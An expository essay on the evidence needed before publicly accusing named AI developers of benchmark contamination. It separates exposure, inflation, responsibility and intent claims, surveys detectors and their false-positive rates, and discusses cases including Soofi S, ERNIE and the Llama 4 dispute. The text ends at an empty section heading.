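# Ethical limits on publicly accusing named AI developers of benchmark contamination

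## What benchmark contamination is and what it means to attribute it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish their models' scores, and buyers, journalists and researchers use them to compare AI models. Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. A model trained on the test items can score higher than its ability warrants. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they infer contamination from the model's behaviour, and some then publicly name the developer. The inference can be wrong, and even a correct one may not establish what the developer did.

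### Why a contaminated score loses its meaning

Benchmark authors often divide their items into splits. Anyone may train on the training split, but the development split is for choosing between versions of a model, and the test split is only for the final measurement. Whether benchmark text in a training corpus is an offence therefore depends on the split. In 2024 a workshop asked researchers to file evidence of contamination in a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) counts 432 reports of contamination in the database, of which 317 concerned test splits, 95 development splits and 20 training splits.

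A benchmark score matters as an estimate of how a model will do on questions outside the test. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, holds 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. Those bugs have already been fixed, so a buyer uses the score to estimate how the model will do on other bugs. This works only while the 500 are a fair sample of tasks that are new to the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. The mark alone doesn't show which student had the key.

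OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2, one of the company's own models, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter anyway, along with roughly the software version that had introduced it, information that appears in the project's public release notes. (Release notes are not a test item, so even this example sits at the edge of the definition.)

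To test a deliberate worst case of exposure to test questions, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a small model, Gemma-4B, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the test questions included. Its score rose from 29% to 65%. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary conditions by mixing paraphrased test items into training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how often such items occur naturally. Scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, and they also rose on MuSR questions that had no paraphrase in the training data. In the group's wider experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so the models had learned real but narrow skills.

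Exposure does not always explain a good result, though. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that training raised scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two problem sets whose sources are on the public web, and by 5.7 points on a private benchmark that could not have leaked. Contamination can hardly have caused those gains, although the comparison does not show whether the model's scores were already too high before training. The claim that test items were in the training data (an exposure claim) should therefore be kept separate from the claim that exposure raised the model's score (an inflation claim).

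### How test items get into training data

Contamination most commonly happens through web crawls. Developers use nearly all the text they can find, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and methods for filtering out test items work less well as the collections grow to trillions of words and word fragments. In the workshop database, 35 reports concern C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 32 concern RedPajama v2, another such collection. SWE-bench is also vulnerable because its tasks come from public code repositories that many developers train on.

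Paraphrases are harder to keep out. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data that the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its model Olmo 3. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same task in other words or supply the insight needed to solve it. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. In one pair, the test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a different function that does this. It would be odd to call that a leak, because any collection of beginner's code will contain such a function. Yet semantic duplicates can still raise scores, and all the standard filters the group tried, run together, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones. *Silicon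 Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions and records of online discussions as other material that survives this kind of cleaning.

Test material also arrives in data that a developer buys from a vendor or receives from a partner. The software company Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, using trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old snapshot of its codebase was "accidentally included in training", which gave the model an advantage on the company's benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor said the size of the effect was unclear and left out the score.

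Fine-tuning is a later stage of training on smaller, selected datasets, which can accidentally include an entire test set. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in a dataset that the Olmo team used for fine-tuning. The team had been reporting its ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. The error occurred even though the project publishes its data and runs its own decontamination, so people should be slow to conclude that the same mistake elsewhere is deliberate.

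The last route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Mansurov and colleagues took teachers trained on GPQA's test questions and had them answer unrelated everyday prompts, then trained students on the answers alone. All four students improved on GPQA. The smallest student's score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, while a teacher without the GPQA training produced no gain. Students also improved after training only on lists of numbers written by the teacher. The evidence for that result is much weaker, because numbers from a teacher without the GPQA training produced most of the same gain in the smallest student, the only one with this control, and the remaining difference is three questions out of 198. If the effect holds up in larger models, it also makes the term "contamination" harder to apply, because such a student has an inflated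 score but its developer could search all its training data and truthfully report finding no test items.

### Why outsiders have to infer

Someone with the training data can at least search it, but few people outside the companies have it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Five of the indicators covered basic properties of the training data, such as its size, languages and whether outsiders can access it. The companies averaged 15% on those five, and eight scored zero; none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

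The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but these summaries are not detailed enough to check for a particular test question. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for them. A dataset compiled from the summaries, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, lists a size band, a cut-off date for data collection, and yes-or-no answers about categories of source. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that still lack one.

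For a closed model, then, the honest entry under "contaminated?" is often "unknown", and Angulo and colleagues argue that reporters of scores should be free to write exactly that. Those who want to get further use a detector, meaning any procedure that infers from a model's behaviour, or from its training data, whether it was trained on given test items. The main kinds are:

- In an overlap search, someone with access to the training data looks for passages that match test items.
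- In a prefix completion test, the tester gives the model the start of a test item and checks whether it reproduces the rest.
- Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs, or from the probabilities it assigns to each piece of a text, whether that text was in its training data.
- Dataset inference pools many weak membership signals to test whether a developer used a whole dataset in training.
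- In a paired comparison, the tester checks whether the model does better, or is more confident, on the original items than on matched new ones; *LastingBench* (2025) describes a method of this type called PaCoST.
- A canary is a random string that benchmark authors put in their files so that they can later recognise a model that trained on them.

These procedures vary widely in reliability. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier tests of membership signals, that these signals can be weak for modern language models.

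### Output, finding, attribution, accusation

Public discussion of contamination conflates four things that need different evidence. One of OpenAI's transcripts illustrates the differences. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others about the benchmark SWE-bench Verified: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Given only one task's identifier, Gemini wrote out details of the task description and the official fix, including line numbers.

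The detector's output is that match between the transcript and the official fix. It is a fact about one run of one procedure.

A finding about the model, such as that Gemini 3 Flash trained on this task, goes further and requires the tester to rule out other explanations for the match. OpenAI, for instance, had a second model check that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. Claims of exposure and claims of inflated scores are both findings, but the transcript alone supports only claims of exposure.

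Attributing contamination means making a responsibility claim, a claim that a particular organisation caused the model's exposure to the test or should have prevented it. In this case, that organisation would be Google, but the transcript contains nothing about how the task reached Google's training data. An accusation of wrongdoing also assigns blame. The most serious accusation is an intent claim, a claim that the organisation knowingly trained on the test to score higher.

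OpenAI reported that all three models, including its own, had trained on at least some of the problems. It said that public repositories make contamination hard for any developer to avoid, and it did not allege misconduct.

A reader from outside the field, told that a company's model is contaminated, may well conclude that the company cheated. Yet several research papers define contamination as accidental. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) refers to "inadvertent inclusion", and *LastingBench* to "unintended overlap". *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) allows for both deliberate and careless entry. Angulo and colleagues, writing about the separate problem of models that find the answers during a test rather than train on them, maintain that "cheated" describes an outcome and not a motive. That is a reasonable convention among specialists, but people who see the word in a headline seem unlikely to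 read it that way.

Even a perfect detector would not show who was responsible for contamination or whether it was deliberate. If an outsider had run one on Grok 4.5, it would have shown that the model trained on Cursor's codebase, but not that the codebase was included by accident. Only the people involved could report that, and even with their account it is not obvious how to divide the responsibility between Cursor and SpaceXAI.

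### Who bears the cost of an error

A false accusation first harms the developer, which loses customers and credibility. It can also harm staff, because accusing a company of intentional contamination in practice means accusing the people who assembled its training data, and colleagues in a small field can often work out who they are. Buyers may drop a model that was as good as its score, and rival developers gain business they did not earn. Researchers are harmed too, because people will be more likely to doubt the next report of contamination, which may be correct.

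Staying silent about a real case of contamination also harms people. Wan and colleagues point out that investors, the media and the public rely on published results to judge which models are most useful, and Angulo and colleagues add that claims about model performance already inform decisions about patients, defendants and job or loan applicants. A developer that filtered its data carefully drops in the rankings below one that did not. The margins are small enough for this to matter. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it. Spiesberger and colleagues measured inflation of 10 to 11 points on a different benchmark and with smaller models, but half that much would account for most of that rise. The people harmed by a missed case are also harder to see than an accused company, because they are scattered and a hospital or small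 firm that bought the wrong model because of its score may never learn why it disappointed.

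## Deciding exactly what to claim

A false accusation does more harm the more it alleges. A developer can recover from a report that some test questions turned up in its training data, because it can withdraw the score, but a report that it cheated is much harder to recover from. Anyone with a detection result therefore has to decide whether to claim only that the model was exposed to test questions, or also that the exposure inflated its score, that the developer was responsible, or that the developer did it deliberately.

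### The evidence each claim needs

An exposure claim needs either training data that contains the test items or behaviour that is very hard to explain any other way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example of such behaviour from a test of four public base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training. Each model was allowed to keep writing after it had answered a benchmark question. Given one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions and a typo ("examble") from the original. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, none of it copied from the prompt.

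Scores alone are much weaker evidence of exposure. In the same paper, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, solved 83.8% of a set of 89 coding tasks but only 68.0% of modified versions of them. The model may have trained on the originals. But Moonshot may instead have tuned it towards that kind of task without using any test items (termed "benchmaxxing" in the paper), or the modified tasks may be harder.

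Claiming that contamination inflated a model's score means comparing that score with what the same model would have scored without the exposure, which nobody has observed. A developer can estimate this by training a second copy of the model with the test items removed from the training data, but outsiders usually can't.

To claim that a company is responsible for contamination, the accuser has to know how the benchmark items got into the training data and who controlled that step. Many companies build products on public base models and inherit whatever those models learned from their training data. If a company's product reproduces HumanEval problems because the base model did, it is true that the product was exposed to the benchmark, but the company is at most at fault for failing to check.

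A claim about intent is about what people knew and wanted. The evidence for it is an instruction, an internal message, an admission, or testimony that someone else can check.

These claims can be true or false in almost any combination, so an accuser has to collect evidence for each one separately. A team could add a test set to its training data on purpose and gain nothing from it. A student model can pick up an inflated score from its teacher even though its own training data contains no test items, as the distillation experiments with GPQA suggest.

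### The Soofi S case

Soofi S is an open language model for German and English, built with federal funding by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. The consortium published a full inventory of the training data and most of the data itself. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* covered the launch on 13 July 2026 and repeated one of the headline results. On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of the science benchmark GPQA, Soofi S beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points.

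A small part of the training mix was QA-base, a dataset the consortium had designed to hold paraphrases of the training splits of 25 benchmarks, in both languages. Other developers do similar things, and training on paraphrased training splits isn't contamination.

On 15 July the machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch said publicly that the published data also contained test material. The consortium confirmed this on 22 July in a revised version of its technical report. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) write in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that QA-base also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA's evaluation set, in English and in machine-translated German.

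GPQA got in through an ordinary mistake. It contains only test questions, but on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the benchmark, they form a single split with the default label "train". The consortium's software selected splits by label, so it included the test questions. When the consortium checked the rest of QA-base, it found that the same kind of mistake had let in three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, though it had not reported scores on any of them.

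On 15 July the evidence for an exposure claim was already about as strong as such evidence gets. The questions were in a published dataset that belonged to a documented training mix, so nobody had to infer exposure from the model's behaviour. The evidence also supported a modest responsibility claim, because the consortium had built QA-base itself rather than buying it from a vendor. It was not yet known how the questions had got in.

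Nothing that came out later supports a claim that the consortium intended the contamination, and a good deal of evidence counts against it. The consortium paraphrased and translated everything in QA-base, not just the test questions. It had nothing to gain from three of the four leaked benchmarks, since it never reported scores on them. It had also published the dataset, which someone trying to cheat would be unlikely to do. Still, an accuser who had gone on to claim intent that day could have made it sound convincing, because QA-base contained paraphrased and translated test questions. Someone who wanted to train on a test without getting caught would probably paraphrase the questions, because the usual filters look for matching text, and might well translate them too.

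By 22 July exposure was beyond dispute, and the consortium had accepted responsibility. Droste and colleagues write that checking whether a split labelled "train" really was a training split "was our responsibility". This admission is useful because it specifies what the developer should have done, which responsibility claims often leave vague. The consortium now checks every source against a list of genuine training splits, which deals with the mistake it made. It also screens its data for runs of words that match test items, but this might not have helped, because the GPQA items in QA-base were paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such filters missed nearly all the semantic duplicates they tested. A critic who had blamed the consortium for skipping the standard word-matching filter would therefore have picked the wrong precaution.

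It is still unclear how much the leaked questions inflated Soofi S's score on GPQA-Diamond. The score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, or about 22 more correct answers out of 198, during annealing, a late phase in which developers train on their best data while lowering the learning rate. Over the same phase the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the audit found no leak for either. The rise on GPQA-Diamond therefore looked like ordinary progress, and the consortium's routine monitoring did not pick it up. Droste and colleagues call it "slow inflation", but they say in the same passage that watching the scores can't distinguish such inflation from real gains, and their disclosure includes no comparison that would. The leaked questions could account for most of the 11 points or for hardly any. To find out, the consortium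 would have to repeat the annealing phase without them, and that phase made up about a quarter of the whole training run.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA-Diamond scores anyway, along with a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA. It recalculated the averages for all 16 models it had compared and reported that the rankings had not changed. The Decoder adds that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the results on test data it had withheld. This is some reassurance about the other scores, though Ellamind helped build the model.

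Withdrawing the scores was right even though the size of the effect was unknown, because they were no longer a fair estimate, whether or not they were too high. The exposure claim alone was enough to get them withdrawn within a week, and nobody had to prove inflation or allege intent. Some readers will still take this claim as an accusation of cheating, so an accuser who means only exposure should say that the evidence does not show whether the exposure was deliberate.

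### How much exposure raises a score

Outsiders can rarely make the comparison needed to show that contamination inflated a model's score. Results from experiments in which researchers deliberately contaminated a model vary too much to provide a substitute figure.

How much contamination raises a score depends heavily on the kind of test. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of small models. Four copies of each question raised the accuracy of a model with 350 million parameters from 45% to 56%, and that of a model with 1.6 billion from 52% to 68%. With 144 copies, both scored about 95%. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did something similar with MATH, a set of competition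 problems for which the model has to write out a solution. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, was almost the same size as the 350-million-parameter model and trained on about as much text for its size. Up to ten copies of the test set made very little difference. Scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies, when the test made up about 2% of that model's training data.

The difference makes sense. A slight preference for the right option is enough to gain marks on a multiple-choice test, while a small model that can't do the mathematics has to recall a long solution nearly word for word. (Clean models of this size score about zero on MATH, so the experiment can't show what exposure does for a model that already solves half the problems.)

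Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the probability their models assigned to the official solutions. After training that included a single copy of the test set, nearly all the models predicted those solutions better than the researchers' extrapolation suggests is possible with any amount of training on clean text. Yet their scores had barely changed. A detector based on token probabilities could therefore correctly identify exposure to the test set in a model whose score barely benefited from it.

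The effect of exposure also fades. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. In a much smaller model, the effect of even 144 copies disappeared after training on enough new text. But when they trained the small model on the same text repeatedly, some of the effect remained.

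Developers nearly always train models further after pre-training, the first and largest stage, and this can bring back an effect of contamination that had faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets into the early part of an extended pre-training run for four models of up to 4 billion parameters, and trained matching models without the test sets for comparison. By the end of the run, the score gap between the contaminated and clean models was close to zero. Both then received the same further training on clean examples, and the gap came back. It was above 2 points in all but one of the reported cases and reached 4 points in the smallest model. These gaps are small, and their size is uncertain because the error bars leave out variation between training runs. Still, a claim that contamination inflated a score should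 name the exact version of the model, because a test of the base model may miss an effect that reappears in the version people use.

The experiments disagree about whether the gains from contamination survive rewording. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, they vanished when the problems were reworded or given new numbers. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one, and fine-tuned versions of two models so that, for each task, one version of each model had seen the answer and one had not. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by nearly as much when the tasks were reworded. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's small models had memorised long strings of text, whereas Singh's much larger ones had learned a link between a task and its answer, which a paraphrase leaves intact.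 Of these experiments, Singh's best shows that exposure causes the gain, but the size of the gain is harder to carry over to real benchmarks, where a good model could solve many of the questions unaided.

Even within one study, the effect can change sign. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of test items. Its accuracy rose by up to 22 points on MuSR, but one set of reworked puzzles lowered it by more than 8 points on ZebraLogic. They also report a rise of 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination, but for Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training, and halfway through there was no gap. The two Qwen models in the same experiment showed the effect more clearly.

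Developers who can search their own training data also find that contamination affects scores unevenly. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. It estimated that HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was also heavily contaminated, but with a large gain in the score, which Bordt and colleagues give as up to 14 points.

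None of this shows how much, if at all, the leaked questions inflated Soofi S's GPQA score. Inflation is more likely because GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and because the consortium spread the questions through the annealing phase and tested the model at the end of it, which left little time for forgetting. On the other hand, QA-base as a whole was only about 0.05% of the annealing data, while paraphrases made up 5% of the examples in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. An honest accuser would call inflation plausible without giving an amount.

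*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked question as wrong. The resulting drop in a model's score is best read as a ceiling on what the model gained directly from the questions known to have leaked, though it is especially easy to mistake for an estimate of inflation. The drop counts every leaked question the model got right, including those it would have got right anyway. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops from 85.2 to 68.6 on this measure and goes from first to last among the four models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it drops from 91% to 17%. But several base models in the Soofi S comparison score above 80% on GSM8K, so unless they are all contaminated too, ERNIE could presumably solve many of those problems without having seen them. It would therefore be fair to write "up to 16.6 points of this average rest on leaked questions", but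 not "contamination inflated this average by 16.6 points".

### Intent and the Llama 4 dispute

Reproducing most of a benchmark doesn't show that a model's developer trained on it deliberately. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K, complete with answers. It's reasonable to suspect intent, but the known accidents look much the same, because a script that takes in a benchmark by mistake usually takes in the whole file. One labelling problem put four benchmarks into Soofi S's training data at once, and the Olmo team's mistake let in half of ZebraLogic. Complete coverage in the original order is good evidence that a model trained on a copy of the benchmark. It doesn't show who put the copy there or whether they knew what it was, because a detector examines the model, which would be the same either way.

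The best-known public accusation of deliberate contamination came from an anonymous post, not a detector. The post began to circulate in English translation almost as soon as Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and its author claimed to have resigned over the project. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the company's leadership had "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets" into post-training, the later stage of training, so that the results would look acceptable. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported the same post as alleging that the leadership had actually mixed them in. The difference matters because the scores would be wrong only if someone had acted on the suggestion.

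AiNews' *Meta Denies Llama 4 AI Benchmark Cheating Allegations* quotes Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, as saying that the claim that Meta trained on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". His denial and the original post could both be accurate if someone proposed using the test sets and the engineers refused. The translated passage names no benchmark and cites no data, so outsiders had little to check. A good detector might have shown whether Llama 4 had trained on particular test items, but not whether anyone had proposed using them.

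A different complaint about Llama 4 was much better documented. Meta had entered a model in LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the entry, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version tuned for conversation, not the model the public could download. The rules did not specifically forbid this, and the name was accurate, but readers had no notice that the result did not apply to the released model. Contamination is hardly relevant here, because visitors to LM Arena write their own questions and there is no fixed test to leak.

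In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, talked about Llama 4 to the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had improved its scores by running different benchmarks on different models. LeCun was leaving to found a start-up, and The Decoder describes him as speaking freely about his old employer. Even so, his quoted remarks are about which model produced which score and don't mention training on test sets. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to boost its scores. These reports support a serious charge of misleading presentation, but they don't confirm the anonymous post's claim that Meta trained on the test, which remains, as in April 2025, an unconfirmed allegation that has been denied.

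Contamination and quoting the score of a special version call for different checks. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the GPQA scores developers reported for their models with scores from its own runs and found that most matched closely. Such a comparison can expose a developer that quotes a special version's score, because the released model will do worse when someone else tests it. It can't reveal contamination, since a model trained on GPQA will get the same inflated score whoever runs the test. Someone who suspects that a company reported the wrong version can therefore test the released model and publish the difference in scores without making any claim about the training data.

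## Choosing a detector that can support a claim about one developer

Before relying on a detector for an exposure claim, an accuser should know its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports contamination where there is none. A few false positives matter little in a survey of fifty models, because readers care about the overall pattern, but a public claim about one developer is wrong if the result for that developer's model is a false positive.

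The table lists the main kinds of evidence roughly in order of how strongly they support an exposure claim, strongest first. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the tester tries to reject.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | Null hypothesis | Can anyone bound the false-positive rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items found in the training data | The data | None | Not a statistical question; the risk is a mistaken match |
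| Random canary | A string planted before release; usually token probabilities | Training did not depend on which string the authors drew | Yes, exactly |
| Long verbatim reproduction | The model's text output | The model never saw the text and produced it by chance | Only by a rough argument |
| Preference for the published item order | Token probabilities | The model has no preference for that order | Yes, if the order is random |
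| Lower score on a fresh equivalent test | The model's answers | The original score is no higher than the new one predicts | For a gap in scores, not for exposure |
| Dataset inference | Usually token probabilities; matched unseen items | The model treats suspect and unseen items alike | Only if the two sets are truly alike |
| Single-item membership inference | Token probabilities | The model did not train on this item | Not for a closed commercial model |

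### Searching the training data

A search of the training data doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched the published training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, because their experiment needed documents that the model had never seen. They compared candidate documents with all 13 parts of the data, about nine terabytes, and discarded 156 that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it. They may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps.

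A match between a benchmark and a training dataset can still mislead. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training set that includes Wikipedia will match it, so the tester has to find the questions as well as the passages. The tester must also search the dataset the developer used. Few developers publish enough to reconstruct their training data, but OLMo 2's published random seed fixes the order of the data, and Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct what the model processed at each step.

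### Why most behavioural tests have no known error rate

A tester who cannot see the training data has to argue from the model's behaviour. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) maintain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that most such arguments fail against a commercial model. They focus mainly on copyright cases, in which a writer wants to convince a judge that a company trained on a particular text, but their reasoning applies equally to a benchmark.

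They begin by making the null hypothesis precise. Suppose a developer has collected a dataset D that contains a text x. The developer tosses a coin, either removes x or leaves it in, and trains a model f. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removed it. The tester computes some number T(f, x), such as how improbable the model finds the text, and flags the model if the number falls in a range S. The false-positive rate is then

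FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], taken over models f trained on D without x.

In this formula, the text is fixed and the training run varies. To measure the rate, the tester would have to train many models like the suspect one, leaving the text out of the training data each time, and count how many the detector flags. Researchers can do this with small models of their own. They can't do it with a closed commercial model, because they don't know its data or training procedure, and they couldn't afford the training runs even if they did.

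Testers therefore use substitutes. They usually run the detector on known negatives, such as texts written after the model was trained, and count how many it flags. But this measures one model on many texts, whereas the definition requires many models on one text. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the two rates differ widely. Suppose that, through some accident of training, half of the models trained without a text x score it as highly familiar, and none of them scores any other unseen text as familiar. A detector that flags familiar texts then has a false-positive rate of 50% on x, but a test on the known negatives shows no errors.

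Later texts also differ from earlier ones in topic and style, so a model can assign higher probability to the earlier ones without having been trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a popular membership test mistaking such differences between Wikipedia articles for evidence of training. Some researchers try to avoid this error by comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cut-off date. Zhang and colleagues reply that stated cut-off dates are unreliable, and that a developer may have collected a given source long before the cut-off, so that neither group was in the training data. The method is also of little use for benchmarks, because most had all their items published at the same time.

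A better substitute is material that the author held back. Maini and colleagues suggest that a writer could compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions are usually more polished than drafts, and that publication changes the rest of the web. In their hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have published a book about "Leo Osborne", and a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" because that name appears in reviews and fan pages, so the test would lead to a false accusation against the developer.

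This objection is somewhat weaker for benchmarks. If a forum post quotes a test question, a model trained on that post has trained on the test item, so the exposure claim is true. But other pages can discuss a benchmark's subject matter or known errors without repeating any question, and these could also make the published items more familiar to the model than the held-back ones. A difference between the two groups would then show that publishing the benchmark affected the model, but not that the developer trained on the test.

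### Random canaries and the bound on false positives

Benchmark authors can escape the problem by planting something random before release. They choose a set X of possible strings, draw one of them, x, with equal probability, and put it in the benchmark's files as a canary. Later, a tester gets the model's probability for every string in X, ranks them from most to least likely, and flags the model if x is among the first k. Zhang and colleagues prove that

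FPR ≤ k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of strings in the set.

Any model whose training did not depend on x ranks the strings in some order, and at most k of them can occupy the first k places. Because the authors drew x at random and the draw had no influence on the model, the chance that x is one of those k is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds for the average over all possible training runs. Nobody has to train a second model, because the probability comes from the authors' draw. Accidents of training also matter little, since a model may give some string an oddly high probability, but the authors are very unlikely to have drawn that string.

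If the canary is a random six-digit number, for example, there are a million possibilities. If the tester has set k at 1 and the canary ranks first, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. A tester who had decided in advance to accept any of the first 100 places could claim only one in 10,000. When there are too many strings to score, the tester can compare the canary with a random sample of the others, but coming first against 999 alternatives supports only one in a thousand. (None of these figures is the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on how common contamination is and how many models the tester tried.)

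The bound holds only if the draw is truly random and the tester chooses k before seeing the ranking. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to write about it. If people discuss a canary online, a model can learn it from those discussions, as it can with Harry Potter. Since a sceptic has only the benchmark creators' word that the draw was random, they would do well to deposit a record of the set and the procedure before release.

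Like any detector, a canary string doesn't show how the test items reached the developer, because every copy of the benchmark carries it, including copies in other people's code repositories and test collections. Somebody may even have pasted the string into a page that contains none of the questions. The tester can report that the model trained on text containing the canary, and can usually infer exposure to the benchmark. The absence of a canary also proves little, since a developer could delete the string and keep the questions.

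Ranking requires token probabilities (tokens are the words and word fragments a model processes), and many companies don't provide them. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by planting multiple-choice questions in the benchmark file. Each group of planted questions contains a trigger phrase, such as an instruction to trust one's intuition, and *DyePack* randomly picks one of the K answer options as the "correct" answer for each phrase. A model that trained on the file learns to choose that option whenever it sees the phrase. A model that didn't train on the file has a 1/K chance of matching the option for each phrase by luck, so its number of matches among B phrases follows a binomial distribution.

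With ten options and one phrase, a clean model matches 10% of the time, and two of the five clean models in the experiment did. With eight phrases, a clean model's chance of matching at least seven is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about one in 1.4 million. Every model that Cheng and colleagues had trained on the test matched at least seven, and no clean model matched more than one. They write that the method "provably prevents false accusations", but it makes them extremely rare rather than impossible, and only when the accusation is of exposure.

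Watermarking spreads the random signal through the questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes using a language model to reword each question so that it favours words from a randomly chosen "green" list. The tester then checks whether the suspect model favours green words more than chance allows. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound because the random list serves the same purpose as the canary. However, STAMP, a related method, compares the probability the model assigns to the published rewording with the probabilities it assigns to private ones, and assumes that a clean model shows no average difference. According to *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), that assumption can fail, and STAMP then raises false alarms at about three times its nominal rate.

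All these methods need preparation before a benchmark is released, so they don't help with most of the benchmarks people argue about. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes a canary, but ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU do not.

### Verbatim reproduction

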